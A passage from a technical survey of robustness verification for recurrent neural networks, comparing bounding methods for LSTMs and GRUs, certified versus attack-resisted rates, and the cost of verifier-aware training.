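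With two layers, using 16 rectangles instead of 4 certifies 11 more images per 100 and reportedly takes 76% longer. The true increase in time is probably larger, because the times listed for 16 rectangles are probably a copying error. They match the times for 4 rectangles on a one-layer network with 128 units to the hundredth of a second at all six values of ε. On the other networks, 16 rectangles took 2.1 to 2.6 times as long as 4, and a similar ratio here would mean about 50 seconds.

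With one layer, the extra planes gave no improvement at this ε. The direction of the cuts can matter more than their number. On the two-layer network, two rectangles placed side by side in one direction certified 64% in 18.98 seconds, almost as many as four rectangles, while two placed in the other direction certified only 23%.

### Gated recurrent units

A GRU has two gates and no separate cell state:

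$$r_t = \sigma(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r), \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z)$$

$$n_t = \tanh\big(U_n x_t + b_n + r_t \odot (W_n h_{t-1} + b'_n)\big)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

The same planes work here, because $1 - \sigma(x)$ equals $\sigma(-x)$, so every product again has the form $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ or $\sigma(x)\,y$. The new difficulty is that $z_t$ appears in both products. Suppose $n_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ both equal 1 and $z_t$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The new hidden state is exactly 1, but bounding the two products with separate intervals gives a range from 0.4 to 1.6. Tilted planes avoid most of this error, because the two products depend on $z_t$ in opposite directions and the slopes largely cancel.

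GRUs have been tested much less. Ko and colleagues derived bounds for them but reported experiments only on simple RNNs and LSTMs, and Ryou and colleagues say only that Prover would extend to them easily. The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' film-review results, in which adding the box raised the share of reviews certified for GRUs by about one percentage point or less, far below the gain for LSTMs. They attribute this to the GRU's simpler update, which has fewer nonlinear functions to relax. The zonotope alone also certified far more reviews for GRUs than for LSTMs, so there may have been less error to remove.

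Training made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues trained some networks to keep the certified bounds tight and others in the ordinary way, then certified and attacked both at an ε of 0.03:

| Network, 32 units | Training | Certified | Resisted the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | ordinary | 0.41% | 44.70% |
| LSTM | with the verifier | 65.29% | 67.61% |
| GRU | ordinary | 0.00% | 47.18% |
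| GRU | with the verifier | 64.58% | 67.14% |

The true share of robust reviews lies between the last two columns. For the ordinary networks, the verifier leaves almost the whole range open. For the specially trained ones, fewer than three reviews in 100 are robust but unverified, so a tighter enclosure would barely improve the result on this task. The special training lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points, but one pass through the training data took 3,487 seconds instead of 9 for the LSTM, and 2,334 instead of 8 for the GRU.

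Two verifiers from 2026 are hard to compare with these. Lin and Hong measure how much splitting neurons improves on linear bounds alone. Xie and Alanwar certify Mamba and similar models for contexts of unlimited length, but at an ε of $10^{-8}$, far below the values used here.
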